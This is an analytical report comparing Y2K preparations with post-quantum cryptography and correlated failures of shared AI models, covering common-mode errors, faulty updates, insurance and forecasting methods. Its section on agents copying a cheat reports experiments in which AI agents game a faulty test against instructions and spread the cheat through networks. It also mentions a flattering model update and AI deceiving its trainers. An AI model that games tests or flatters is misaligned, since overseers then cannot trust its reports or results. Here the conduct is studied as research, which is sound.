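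*Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that American, British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies called for faster replacement of vulnerable encryption. The NCSC urged prompt action but kept its 2031 target, while NIST promised a more aggressive timetable on 3 December, only 37 days after publishing its last one. Soghoian feared that panic would lead to a rapid upgrade "without Y2K's years of planning and testing", which could itself put important systems out of action. Y2K offers some support for this fear, since a repair that engineers had tested only in sections caused the American spy-satellite station to fail.

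### Dated and undated threats

| | Y2K | 2038 | Quantum attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Midnight, one time zone at a time | One known instant worldwide | Unknown |
| Testing | Set the clock forward | Set the clock forward | Test the replacement, but not the attack |
| Inventory | Find two-digit years | Find 32-bit counts of seconds | Find vulnerable encryption, including in suppliers' products |
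| Incentive to act | Visible failure on a known day | Visible failure, but still years away | Harm may be secret and fall on other people |

Finding the affected systems is a problem in all three cases. Many organisations had no accurate list of their computers when they began work on Y2K, and encryption is often hidden inside products that organisations buy. EconoTimes reported that in October 2026 GAO reviewed three preparatory practices at 24 federal agencies and found that none had fully addressed them, with gaps that included inventories and test plans. Vought told agencies to search with automated tools. Y2K repairs became much cheaper once such tools improved. The executive order also called for guidance by March 2027 on what a list of a product's encryption should contain.

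An unknown date makes it easier to postpone the work. Suppose the chance that a powerful enough quantum computer appears is 5 per cent each year. A manager who waits one more year adds little risk and can justify another delay the same way the next year, but over the nine years to 2035 the risk grows to 37 per cent (1 − 0.95⁹). An unknown date also makes it harder to learn from a quiet period. After January 2000, everyone could see that Yardeni's recession had not arrived, but a forecast of a quantum computer "in the coming decade" can go unfulfilled for ten years without being wrong.

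Waiting also does more harm than it did with Y2K. A firm that started late on Y2K lost nothing if it finished in time. An organisation that delays new encryption keeps sending data that an eavesdropper can store, and no later repair can make those copies safe. It also cannot rely on fix on failure, because its computers will keep working normally while someone else reads the data.

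## Shared AI models: what is known about failures that coincide

Many organisations now also share AI models. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program trained on huge amounts of text to write answers, reports and computer code. Its developer usually sells access over the internet, so a bank, a hospital and a power company may all depend on the same model without knowing it.

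Failures of AI models could coincide in four ways, none of which has a known date. One model could give many organisations the same wrong answers, or different models could make the same mistakes. A developer could send a faulty update to every customer. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision, could copy bad behaviour from one another. Copying would be a cascading failure, while the other three would be common-mode failures.

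### Ten firms and one model

Suppose that ten firms use AI to approve payments, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of a serious error on any day. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten firms err on the same day is

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

or one in a hundred billion billion. If the firms share one model, and every error comes from that model and reaches all of them, the chance is 1 per cent. All ten would then err together about once every hundred days.

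Most real cases would fall somewhere in between. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, describes them with a formula that works much like the beta-factor model for spare equipment. Let *q* be the chance of a shared error that hits every firm, and *r* the chance that a firm errs by itself on any other day. For *n* firms,

P(all err) = q + (1 − q)rⁿ

If a tenth of each firm's errors come from the shared model, *q* is 0.1 per cent and the second term is close to zero.

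| Source of the errors | Chance that at least one firm errs on a given day | Chance that all ten err |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm separately | 9.6% | 10⁻²⁰ |
| A tenth from the shared model | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| All from the shared model | 1% | 1% |

Every row has the same average of one error every ten days. With a shared model, the errors fall on fewer days, with more errors on each. A firm that checks only its own error rate will not notice the difference.

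The same arithmetic applies to the safeguards developers put around AI. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail a tenth of the time. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if their failures are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compared seven real safety techniques and tentatively concluded that many of them could fail under the same conditions. Their analysis was theoretical and did not measure how often such joint failures occur.

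The bottom row of the table also holds only if the model's error reaches every firm on the same day. At the rollover, every computer had to handle the same new date. But firms that share an AI model usually give it different work. A model that misreads a rare kind of invoice, for example, will fail only at firms that submit one. Many firms will fail together only if something exposes them to the same problem at about the same time.

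### When employers share a model

Many organisations do give a model nearly the same input when they screen job applications. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated employers filling the same kind of job who interviewed only the top quarter of applicants.

If all 20 employers use one model, they choose the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75 per cent get no interview anywhere. If each employer chose a quarter at random, only about 0.3 per cent would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent of applicants still got no interview. Some of them were probably unsuitable for the job, so not every shared rejection was a mistake.

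Kim and colleagues also simulated a market in which each employer had one vacancy. When all the employers used the same model, the best applicants were less likely to be hired, but those who were hired tended to get employers they preferred. Employers hired best when they used the newest models, even though those models made similar errors. Each employer therefore has good reason to choose the same few leading models as its competitors, which makes shared errors more likely across the market.

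### Different models, same wrong answers

Chen points out that businesses can now choose among hundreds of models from dozens of suppliers. Using several would protect them well if the models failed on different tasks. Kim and colleagues, Chen, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave many models the same questions to test whether this happens.

| Study | Models and questions | Result | Comparison |
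|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 71 models, 14,042 multiple-choice questions | When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time | 33% if they chose wrong answers at random |
| Kim and colleagues | 349 models, 12,032 multiple-choice questions | The same measure was 42% | 13% if they chose wrong answers at random |
| Kohli | 9 models, 1,000 questions about pairs of sentences | All nine were wrong on 51 questions | Fewer than 1 if errors were independent |
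| Chen | 67 models, 330 mathematics problems | All 67 were wrong on 17 problems | About 7, predicted from how errors correlated between pairs |

Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer errors but share more of those that remain. However, comparing their agreement with random choice overstates the connection between models, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and even unrelated models would choose the same one more often than chance.

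Kohli's models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli converted the average correlation between the models' errors, 0.391, into a number of independent votes:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The nine models' votes were therefore equivalent to little more than two independent votes. Kohli's corresponding figure for human judges was 5.8, which suggests that people also share errors, but less often. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. People had disagreed about many of the questions, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible.

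Correlations between pairs of models cannot show how many problems every model will get wrong. Chen found 2.5 times as many of these problems as the correlations predicted, though with only 17 cases the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.4. Chen also found that removing the answer options from multiple-choice questions made shared failures more common. At least one model answered each of 79 science questions correctly with the options, but every model failed on the same ten without them. Most business tasks have no list of options, so multiple-choice tests probably underestimate how often all models fail.

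A common precaution is to have a model from one developer check the work of a model from another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. If each accepts a share *p* of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both accept) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, inferring each model's judgements from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model accepts 10 per cent of false claims, that change reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 4.2 to 3.3 per cent. Keeping the original pair but reducing each model's error rate to 8 per cent would have the same effect.

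In the tests, using a checker from a different model family had a small and inconsistent benefit. With one way of reading the models, shared errors fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent of false claims, but with another they rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. A more accurate checker may therefore be a better choice than one from a different family.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked each model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, each model's answers are consistent, and the check misses the error.

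These tests are strong evidence that a second model with a different name is a weaker backup than it appears. They cannot show how often the same difficult problem would reach many organisations on the same day.

### One update for every customer

A faulty update can make many computers fail at once. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent one to Windows computers that ran its software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. Airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters all had trouble because they used the same product. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand, which took days in some places.

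The CrowdStrike failure came from an ordinary programming error and did not involve language models. But it shows how large a common-mode failure can be when a supplier updates all its customers at once. It also shows that withdrawing an update does not repair machines that have already crashed.

A faulty update to an AI model would probably be harder to notice than a crash. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT in a way that made it excessively flattering, and began to withdraw the change three days later. Nothing had crashed, and each answer looked normal by itself. The error in the Sheffield screening program was hard to catch for the same reason. If an AI model became slightly worse at reading medical notes, the decline might also go unnoticed for some time.

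Customers who connect their own software to a model can often choose a dated version, as Chen did for the tests, and move to a newer one when they are ready. If firms move at different times, the first can warn the others, much as countries farther east could at the rollover. The CrowdStrike failure and OpenAI's update are not enough to estimate how often a developer will release a seriously faulty model.

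### Agents that copy a cheat

A fault could also start with one agent and spread to others. Agents increasingly work in teams and build on each other's results, so one agent can use another's bad solution as an example. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents.

Each agent had to write a program that would go through several tests. One faulty test had a wrong answer marked as correct, so a correct program would fail it. Agents had instructions not to work around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing a program that gave the wrong answer for that test's input.

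Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' programs, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each one. Of the agents that saw a cheating program marked "accepted", 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then changed one feature of the record at a time to find out why. When the record also included an audit reversing the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Approval encouraged copying, but a rejected program still showed the next agent how to pass the test. Catching a cheat may therefore do little good if other agents can still read it.

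Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far one cheat could spread. Each agent worked on the same problem for several rounds and could see the latest programs of six neighbours, without any marks. Vaid programmed one agent in each network to always cheat, and another 64 always submitted honest work.

In networks where the honest agents gave no warnings, 11 per cent of the other agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30 per cent cheated three rounds later. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When the honest agents warned their neighbours that the test was faulty, 12 per cent cheated after three rounds. In a smaller experiment, warnings were much less effective once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, and 82 per cent of agents still cheated.

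The difference between 44 and 2 per cent does not by itself prove that agents copied their neighbours, because Vaid did not randomly assign which agents had cheating neighbours after the first round, and agents also cheated more often when they saw honest programs fail. The experiments that changed only the record are better evidence of copying.

When Vaid gave the networks a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the agents used the same OpenAI model, so they were likely to respond to a cheat in the same way. In a separate experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. A network with several kinds of model might therefore have stopped the spread. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the safest model may depend on the task.

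Vaid's experiments covered only programming tasks. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case outside the laboratory in which bad behaviour seems to have spread through a message board, though mainly among agents that were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

### Insurers and their regulators

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but the evidence on shared AI failures comes almost entirely from tests, simulations and experiments. None of these studies records a shared AI model causing failures across several infrastructure sectors at once.

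Correlated failures are a particular problem for insurers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent daily chance of an AI error. If the errors are independent, the insurer will receive about ten claims a day and rarely more than 20. If the firms all use one model and its errors affect them all on the same day, the insurer will receive no claims on about 99 days out of 100 and 1,000 claims on the other. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve to pay 1,000 claims at once.

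Insurers can limit their losses from a hurricane by covering firms in different regions. Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* explains that this does not work for a flaw in a widely used model, which could affect many countries and industries. Insurers also cannot see which models their customers use, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Without a map of these dependencies, they cannot add up their exposure to one supplier. CSIS concluded that no insurer had yet put a credible price on that exposure.

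CSIS reports that more than 60 American insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies. State insurance regulators had approved over 80 per cent of large insurers' requests by April, according to a news report that CSIS cites. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three standard exclusions for injury, property damage or certain other harms arising from generative AI. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes their definition of generative AI, which covers any trained system that can create text, images, audio, video or code. The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals.

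Regulatory approval allows insurers to use the standard AI exclusions but does not require them to. In July 2026, one of the people who wrote the exclusions did not know how many insurers were using them. Older policies may still cover AI because they do not mention it, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that cyber or property insurance may pay for some business interruptions. The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

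The exclusions are weak evidence that insurers expect a simultaneous failure, because they also apply to a single firm's mistake. Lawsuits gave insurers a more immediate reason to want them. There were almost 11 times as many American lawsuits over AI in 2025 as in 2021, and many concerned copyright, patents or privacy.

A few insurers sell cover for AI. According to CSIS, they offer at most $25–50 million per customer, which might pay for one firm's loss but would not protect an insurer from thousands of claims at once. For losses on that scale, CSIS proposes that the US government prepare a fund of last resort, as it did for nuclear accidents and terrorism. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, however, argues that private insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry works together.

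Financial regulators have begun to warn about the danger of relying on a small number of AI providers. Insurance Business' *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* cites a study of this danger by the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the European Union's financial system. In the United States, state insurance regulators adopted guidance in 2023 that covers insurers' own use of AI but not their customers' use of it.

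Published loss estimates call for the same caution as the Y2K forecasts. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that the AI insurer AIUC and a co-author from the broker Aon described a severe event with about $100 billion in direct losses. The wider cost could reach trillions if insurers then withdrew cover and businesses used less AI. This is a scenario, not a forecast, and both companies earn money from insurance.

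If such an event occurred soon, much of the cost might fall on the firms that use AI. Developers' contracts often limit what they must pay customers, and CSIS cites reports that OpenAI has only about $300 million of insurance coverage.

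## Which Y2K methods carry over to AI

Because there are so few records of shared AI failures, people arguing about the danger often turn to Y2K, and they draw opposite lessons from it. Willies (2026), in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids*, accepts that the date fault was real but argues that commercial interests inflated the fear of it, and that executives now use fear of AI to justify layoffs and enormous investment. Strom (2026), in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID Rolled Up*, suspects that someone planned the latest AI panic in advance, but concedes that "there is no direct proof".

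In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist Mueller (2026) places AI in a long line of alarms, though he does not mention Y2K. His examples include warnings after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and a scholar's 1979 statement that nuclear war was unavoidable. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* likewise calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong.

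Nobody could add a correct prediction of human extinction to such a list. Mueller also agrees with a newspaper editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". If so, some of the warnings may have failed to come true because people acted on them.

Mueller's complaint that a forecast of a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade is almost impossible to refute is stronger. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance at 0.1 per cent and an alarmist puts it at 10 per cent. The probability of a decade without extinction is 99.9 per cent on the sceptic's view and 90 per cent on the alarmist's. After such a decade, someone who had trusted them equally at the start would favour the sceptic by only 53 to 47.

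Others cite Y2K as a success. Mogull (2026), chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, wrote in *Anthropic's Mythos is Here* that Y2K went well because people treated it as a systemic problem with a hard deadline and gave it national resources. He was responding to an Anthropic model that could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system. Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, also considers Y2K a challenge "successfully met". He worries less about doomsday than about AI hidden in banking, telecommunications and energy, where even people who refuse to use it will depend on it. The columnist Noonan, in *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*, wanted the same urgency but implied that the Y2K threat was not real, urging people to act "as if this is Y2K, only real".

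Sceptics who cite Y2K as proof that AI warnings are exaggerated must assume that little would have gone wrong without the repairs, while advocates who cite it as proof that coordination prevents disasters must assume that the unrepaired faults would together have caused a disaster. The dispute over the repairs did not settle either assumption. Willies and Mogull need weaker assumptions, because some firms did sell unnecessary work, and the deadline and the money did get repairs done. But they, like the sceptics and advocates, must also assume that AI resembles Y2K in the ways that matter to their argument.

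Sceptics have a better argument that does not depend on Y2K. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI affects the economy only as organisations put it to use, a process that may be slow enough for institutions to adapt. This is a good reason to doubt a sudden transformation, but it is less reassuring about common-mode failure, because a product that took years to spread can still receive a faulty update everywhere within an hour.

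### How alike the problems are

| Feature | Y2K | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Known fault | Programmers understood it years ahead | Testers know some faults, but not all |
| Fixed date | Midnight on 31 December 1999 | None |
| Stable code | A program stayed the same until someone changed it | Developers often replace models, and one model can answer the same question differently |
| Testable repair | Set the clock forward and check the result | Repeat the test cases, though new cases may still fail |
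| Agreed correct behaviour | One right age, date or payment | People may disagree about a good summary or decision |
| Adaptation and attack | The fault did not respond to repairs | Agents can find ways round tests, and attackers look for new weaknesses |

*10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K* (Bryan, 2026) makes several of these points, and adds that a senator could understand a computer that treats the year 2000 as 1900 but might struggle with an AI that deceives its trainers. The most important difference is probably that programmers knew how to repair Y2K faults. They could read a faulty date comparison and correct it, whereas AI developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line, so they often have no particular line to correct.

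Testing an AI model is also less informative than setting a computer's clock forward to check for Y2K faults. A developer can test a model on a million examples and still not know which unusual request will expose a fault next year.

AI has some practical advantages over equipment with embedded chips. A developer can copy a model, test the copy as often as it likes and correct the version that all its customers use, none of which was possible with a chip buried in concrete.

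### Inventories, samples and failure steps

An AI inventory would list each model an organisation uses, including those inside products it buys, with the version, the task and the person responsible. Mogull puts inventory ahead of faster repairs because some organisations do not know what software they run. He recommends tools that update the list continuously and a "software bill of materials" that names the components of each program. He does not describe an organisation that has followed this advice.

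Even a complete AI inventory would be less informative than a Y2K inventory was. Once programmers had found the date fields, they knew where to look for the fault. A list of AI models shows only who will be exposed when someone finds a fault, and it goes out of date whenever a supplier changes models without telling its customers.

Sampled testing transfers more easily, and researchers have already used it to measure errors that models share. If a hospital checks *n* randomly chosen summaries of patients' notes and finds no serious error, it can be 95 per cent confident that the serious error rate is at most about 3 ÷ *n*. For 3,000 summaries, that limit is 0.1 per cent, so a hospital that produces 1,000 summaries a day could still average one serious error a day.

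This limit applies only to the model version and kinds of patient tested. Kraft could test a factory controller once because its program would be the same the next month. A hospital would have to repeat the test after each model update. An attacker would choose the requests most likely to make the model fail, so a random sample cannot set an upper limit on the risk from attacks.

For the failure steps, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends event trees, which trace a fault forward to its possible consequences, and fault trees, which trace a harm back to its causes. The calculation for embedded chips was a simple event tree. Mogull gives an example of why the later steps matter. Anthropic's model found many flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any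 of them from another computer.

The probabilities in an AI event tree can change quickly. In a test on the Firefox browser, an earlier Anthropic model produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while a newer one produced 181 working attacks. No Y2K date fault became that much easier to trigger from one year to the next. An estimate for an AI attack should therefore give a date and name the model the attacker is assumed to have.

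### Drills and dependency maps

Organisers of an AI drill have to invent the failure because they can't set a clock forward to test for it, as Y2K testers could. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes exercises in which developers and their customers respond to a stolen model, malicious inputs or tampering with the training process. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends regular exercises for AI companies, government agencies and the firms that supply computing power, so that staff remember what to do.

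Some governments may already hold such drills. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries partly on whether they have held emergency exercises with AI scenarios since 2024, but a country could meet that criterion even if its staff learned nothing from the exercise.

The clock test at the Swedish nuclear plant revealed a fault that nobody had thought of. A drill built around an invented failure, like the power industry's communications drills, cannot do that, though it can test how people respond. The closest AI equivalent of the clock test may be to switch the model off for an afternoon, in a setting where this is safe. If a department that is not listed as using the model stops working, the organisers have found a dependency they had missed.

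Switching models off is also one of the main emergency measures. Companies have already restricted access to models after minor incidents, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, and *AI Security Priorities* suggests returning automatically to an earlier version known to be safe. But withdrawing a model can itself cause a simultaneous failure if customers have forgotten how to work without it, so they also need to practise doing that.

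Analysts could use the Pentagon's thin-line analysis to map AI dependencies. For a hospital, they might start with prescribing, then trace the information back through the patient record and the program that summarises it to the AI model, the model's developer and the data centre where the model runs. The map could show that two hospitals with different record systems rely on the same model.

AI agents make such a map harder to draw because they may choose different tools each time they do a task. The mapper would have to record which services an agent may use and limit that list. The mapper would also need a rule for when to stop, or the work could expand as it did in the US Air Force.

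### A faulty update in 200 hospitals

Suppose 200 hospitals use the same model to summarise patients' notes. The forecast is the chance that, within a year, one faulty update causes doctors at ten or more hospitals to prescribe drugs their patients are allergic to. The percentages below are invented, and each is the chance of a step happening if the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Test that would revise it |
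|---|---|---|
| The developer makes an update that omits some allergies | 10% | Count serious faults in past updates |
| The developer's tests miss the fault | 30% | Plant faults in trial versions and count how many the tests catch |
| At least half the hospitals install the update within a week | 50% | Ask how many accept updates automatically |
| Staff do not notice the omissions in time | 40% | Show staff faulty summaries of invented patients |
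| Doctors at ten or more hospitals prescribe a harmful drug | 50% | Check how often doctors rely on the summary alone |

0.10 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.003

Multiplying the five guessed probabilities gives 0.3 per cent a year, but this estimate is very uncertain. Each guess looks reasonable on its own, but doubling all five raises the estimate to 9.6 per cent and halving them lowers it to 0.009 per cent, a roughly thousandfold range.

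The steps are also related. A fault that gets past the developer's tests probably produces a summary that looks normal, as the wrong results in Sheffield did, so hospital staff are likely to miss it too. The 40 per cent estimate of how often staff miss a fault should cover only faults that pass the tests. If staff would miss 80 per cent of those, the forecast doubles to 0.6 per cent.

A test can replace some of the guesswork. Suppose 20 hospitals try the exercise with invented patients, and staff at 14 of them miss the omissions. If the forecaster gives the original guess of 40 per cent the same weight as results from ten hospitals, four of which missed the fault, the combined estimate is

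(4 + 14) ÷ (10 + 20) = 60%

and the forecast rises from 0.3 to 0.45 per cent. The exercise must use faults as subtle as those that get past the developer, or it will make the staff look too reliable.

The table also helps the developer choose a precaution. It could send each update to ten hospitals and wait two weeks before releasing it to the rest. If that reduced the third probability from 50 to 10 per cent, the original forecast would fall to 0.06 per cent. The delay would help only if someone at the ten hospitals was looking for errors. Withdrawing the update would not correct the summaries already in patients' records, so the hospitals would also need to know which version produced each one.

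### Borrowed losses

The hospital forecast estimates how likely a failure is but not how much it would cost. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes borrowing a distribution of losses or delays from a similar process that has a longer record. A warehouse that introduces an AI-driven robot, for example, could start with the data for older robots and add a small chance of an extreme failure:

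F_AI(x) = (1 − ε)F(x) + εG(x)

Here F(x) is the share of the older robots' losses that were no larger than *x*, G(x) is the same share for extreme failures, and ε is the chance that a loss comes from the extreme group. Experts choose the initial ε, and the forecaster adjusts it as data on the AI arrive. Perrier applies the approach to a simulated three-stage delivery business.

The main difficulty is that ε, the probability that a failure is extreme, can affect the estimated average loss more than all the borrowed data. Suppose an ordinary failure costs £10,000 on average and an extreme one £10 million. The average loss is about £11,000 if ε is 0.01 per cent and about £110,000 if it is 1 per cent. To rule out an ε of 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, we would need to observe about 300 failures with no extreme one among them. Ruling out 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000.

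If one update causes failures at 200 hospitals, however, the forecaster has learned about only one faulty update. Perrier accounts for links between stages using copulas, formulas that combine separate distributions into a joint one. But two copulas can fit everyday losses equally well and still give different estimates of how often extreme losses coincide, so data from ordinary days can't show which is right.

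Yardeni also borrowed his loss estimate, taking the depth of the recession he predicted from the oil crisis. Perrier's method is better because it tests whether the borrowed distribution still fits and provides a way to replace it if it doesn't. The method suits frequent, separate failures such as warehouse errors, but for a rare failure shared by many firms, the result will depend mostly on the experts' choice of ε.

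### Scenarios with and without probabilities

Touzet and colleagues want forecasters to combine detailed scenarios with estimates of how likely and how harmful each step is. They criticise developers for relying on tests of what a model can do, which measure a source of danger but not the resulting harm. Jones's Y2K forecast had a similar gap. A scenario that traced events through to the harm would at least have exposed it.

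Where data are lacking, Touzet and colleagues recommend structured expert estimates, with checks on the experts' calibration, such as whether events they give a 20 per cent chance happen about 20 per cent of the time. This is better than relying on a single confident forecaster. But experts may still share the same sources, as Anderson did when he drew on Yardeni, and a good record on common events does not guarantee good judgement about an unprecedented one.

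*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that likelihoods are too uncertain to plan by. It proposes planning around what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises. It notes that influenza topped Britain's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19.

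Their method covers four kinds of threat, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and loss of control over an AI system. For each kind, they choose scenarios that differ as much as possible, then rate whether a government capability would help, whether it would be ready in time and whether anything could replace it. In a pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules tested. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities rated had no substitute. If each of those 12 had an independent 90 per cent chance of being ready, there would be only a 28 per cent chance that all of them were ready (0.9¹²).

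The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and the researchers did the rating themselves, so they treat the ranking as an illustration. The method leaves out likelihoods, but it still gives each scenario equal weight because it counts the scenarios in which a capability helps. Adding several similar scenarios can therefore change the ranking. Mengesha and colleagues point to an American list in which 12 of 15 planning scenarios involved terrorism.

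Their approach is a good way to find measures that help in many kinds of crisis, such as deciding who has the authority to shut down a model. A government with a limited budget will still need rough probabilities to choose among more specialized measures.

### Records that could explain a quiet outcome

Bryan expects AI safety to suffer from the prevention paradox, in which people repair a fault, nothing happens, and everyone decides the experts were wrong. But the outcome would be just as quiet if the experts had been wrong. To tell the difference later, organisations need to start keeping records before they make the repairs.

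Forecasters could publish two probabilities for each failure, one with the planned safeguards and one without, along with a date and a definition of failure. They could do the same for smaller, more common events. A forecast of a 0.3 per cent chance of harm at ten hospitals may take centuries to check, but a forecast that 5 per cent of hospitals will report a wrong summary can be scored within a year.

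A repair log should record each fault, its expected effect and what happened when someone tested the system without the repair. It should also count the systems found to be sound and record whether replaced parts would have failed. Staff at the Auckland sewage works never found this out. The log should include the normal failure rate before the repairs, which most Y2K surveys lacked.

Staff are more likely to report mistakes and near misses if they do not expect punishment. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* recommends "blameless" reviews after an emergency for this reason. An outside body could hold the reports, since the organisations that ran the Y2K repairs also wrote much of the history of those repairs.

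The most useful evidence would come from unrepaired systems. In January 2000, a firm could have run an unrepaired copy of its payroll program on a separate computer, using real data, to see what it would have paid people. With customers' permission, an AI developer could likewise run an old version of a model on copies of their requests without acting on its answers. This would show which errors the new version avoided, but not whether staff would have caught those errors.

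If a new safeguard cannot reach all 200 hospitals at once, the organisers could draw lots to decide which 100 receive it first, then compare the two groups. Suppose 12 of the waiting hospitals and four of the protected ones have a serious error. The safeguard probably helped, but if one update caused all 16 errors, the comparison shows how well the safeguard dealt with that fault, not how often such faults occur.

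The waiting hospitals may also benefit from the safeguard, because a protected hospital may report a fault that the developer then corrects for everyone. The two groups would then look more alike, and the safeguard would seem less useful than it was. Careless firms benefited from other people's Y2K repairs in the same way. The organisers should record when each correction reached the waiting hospitals and count the errors before that date separately.
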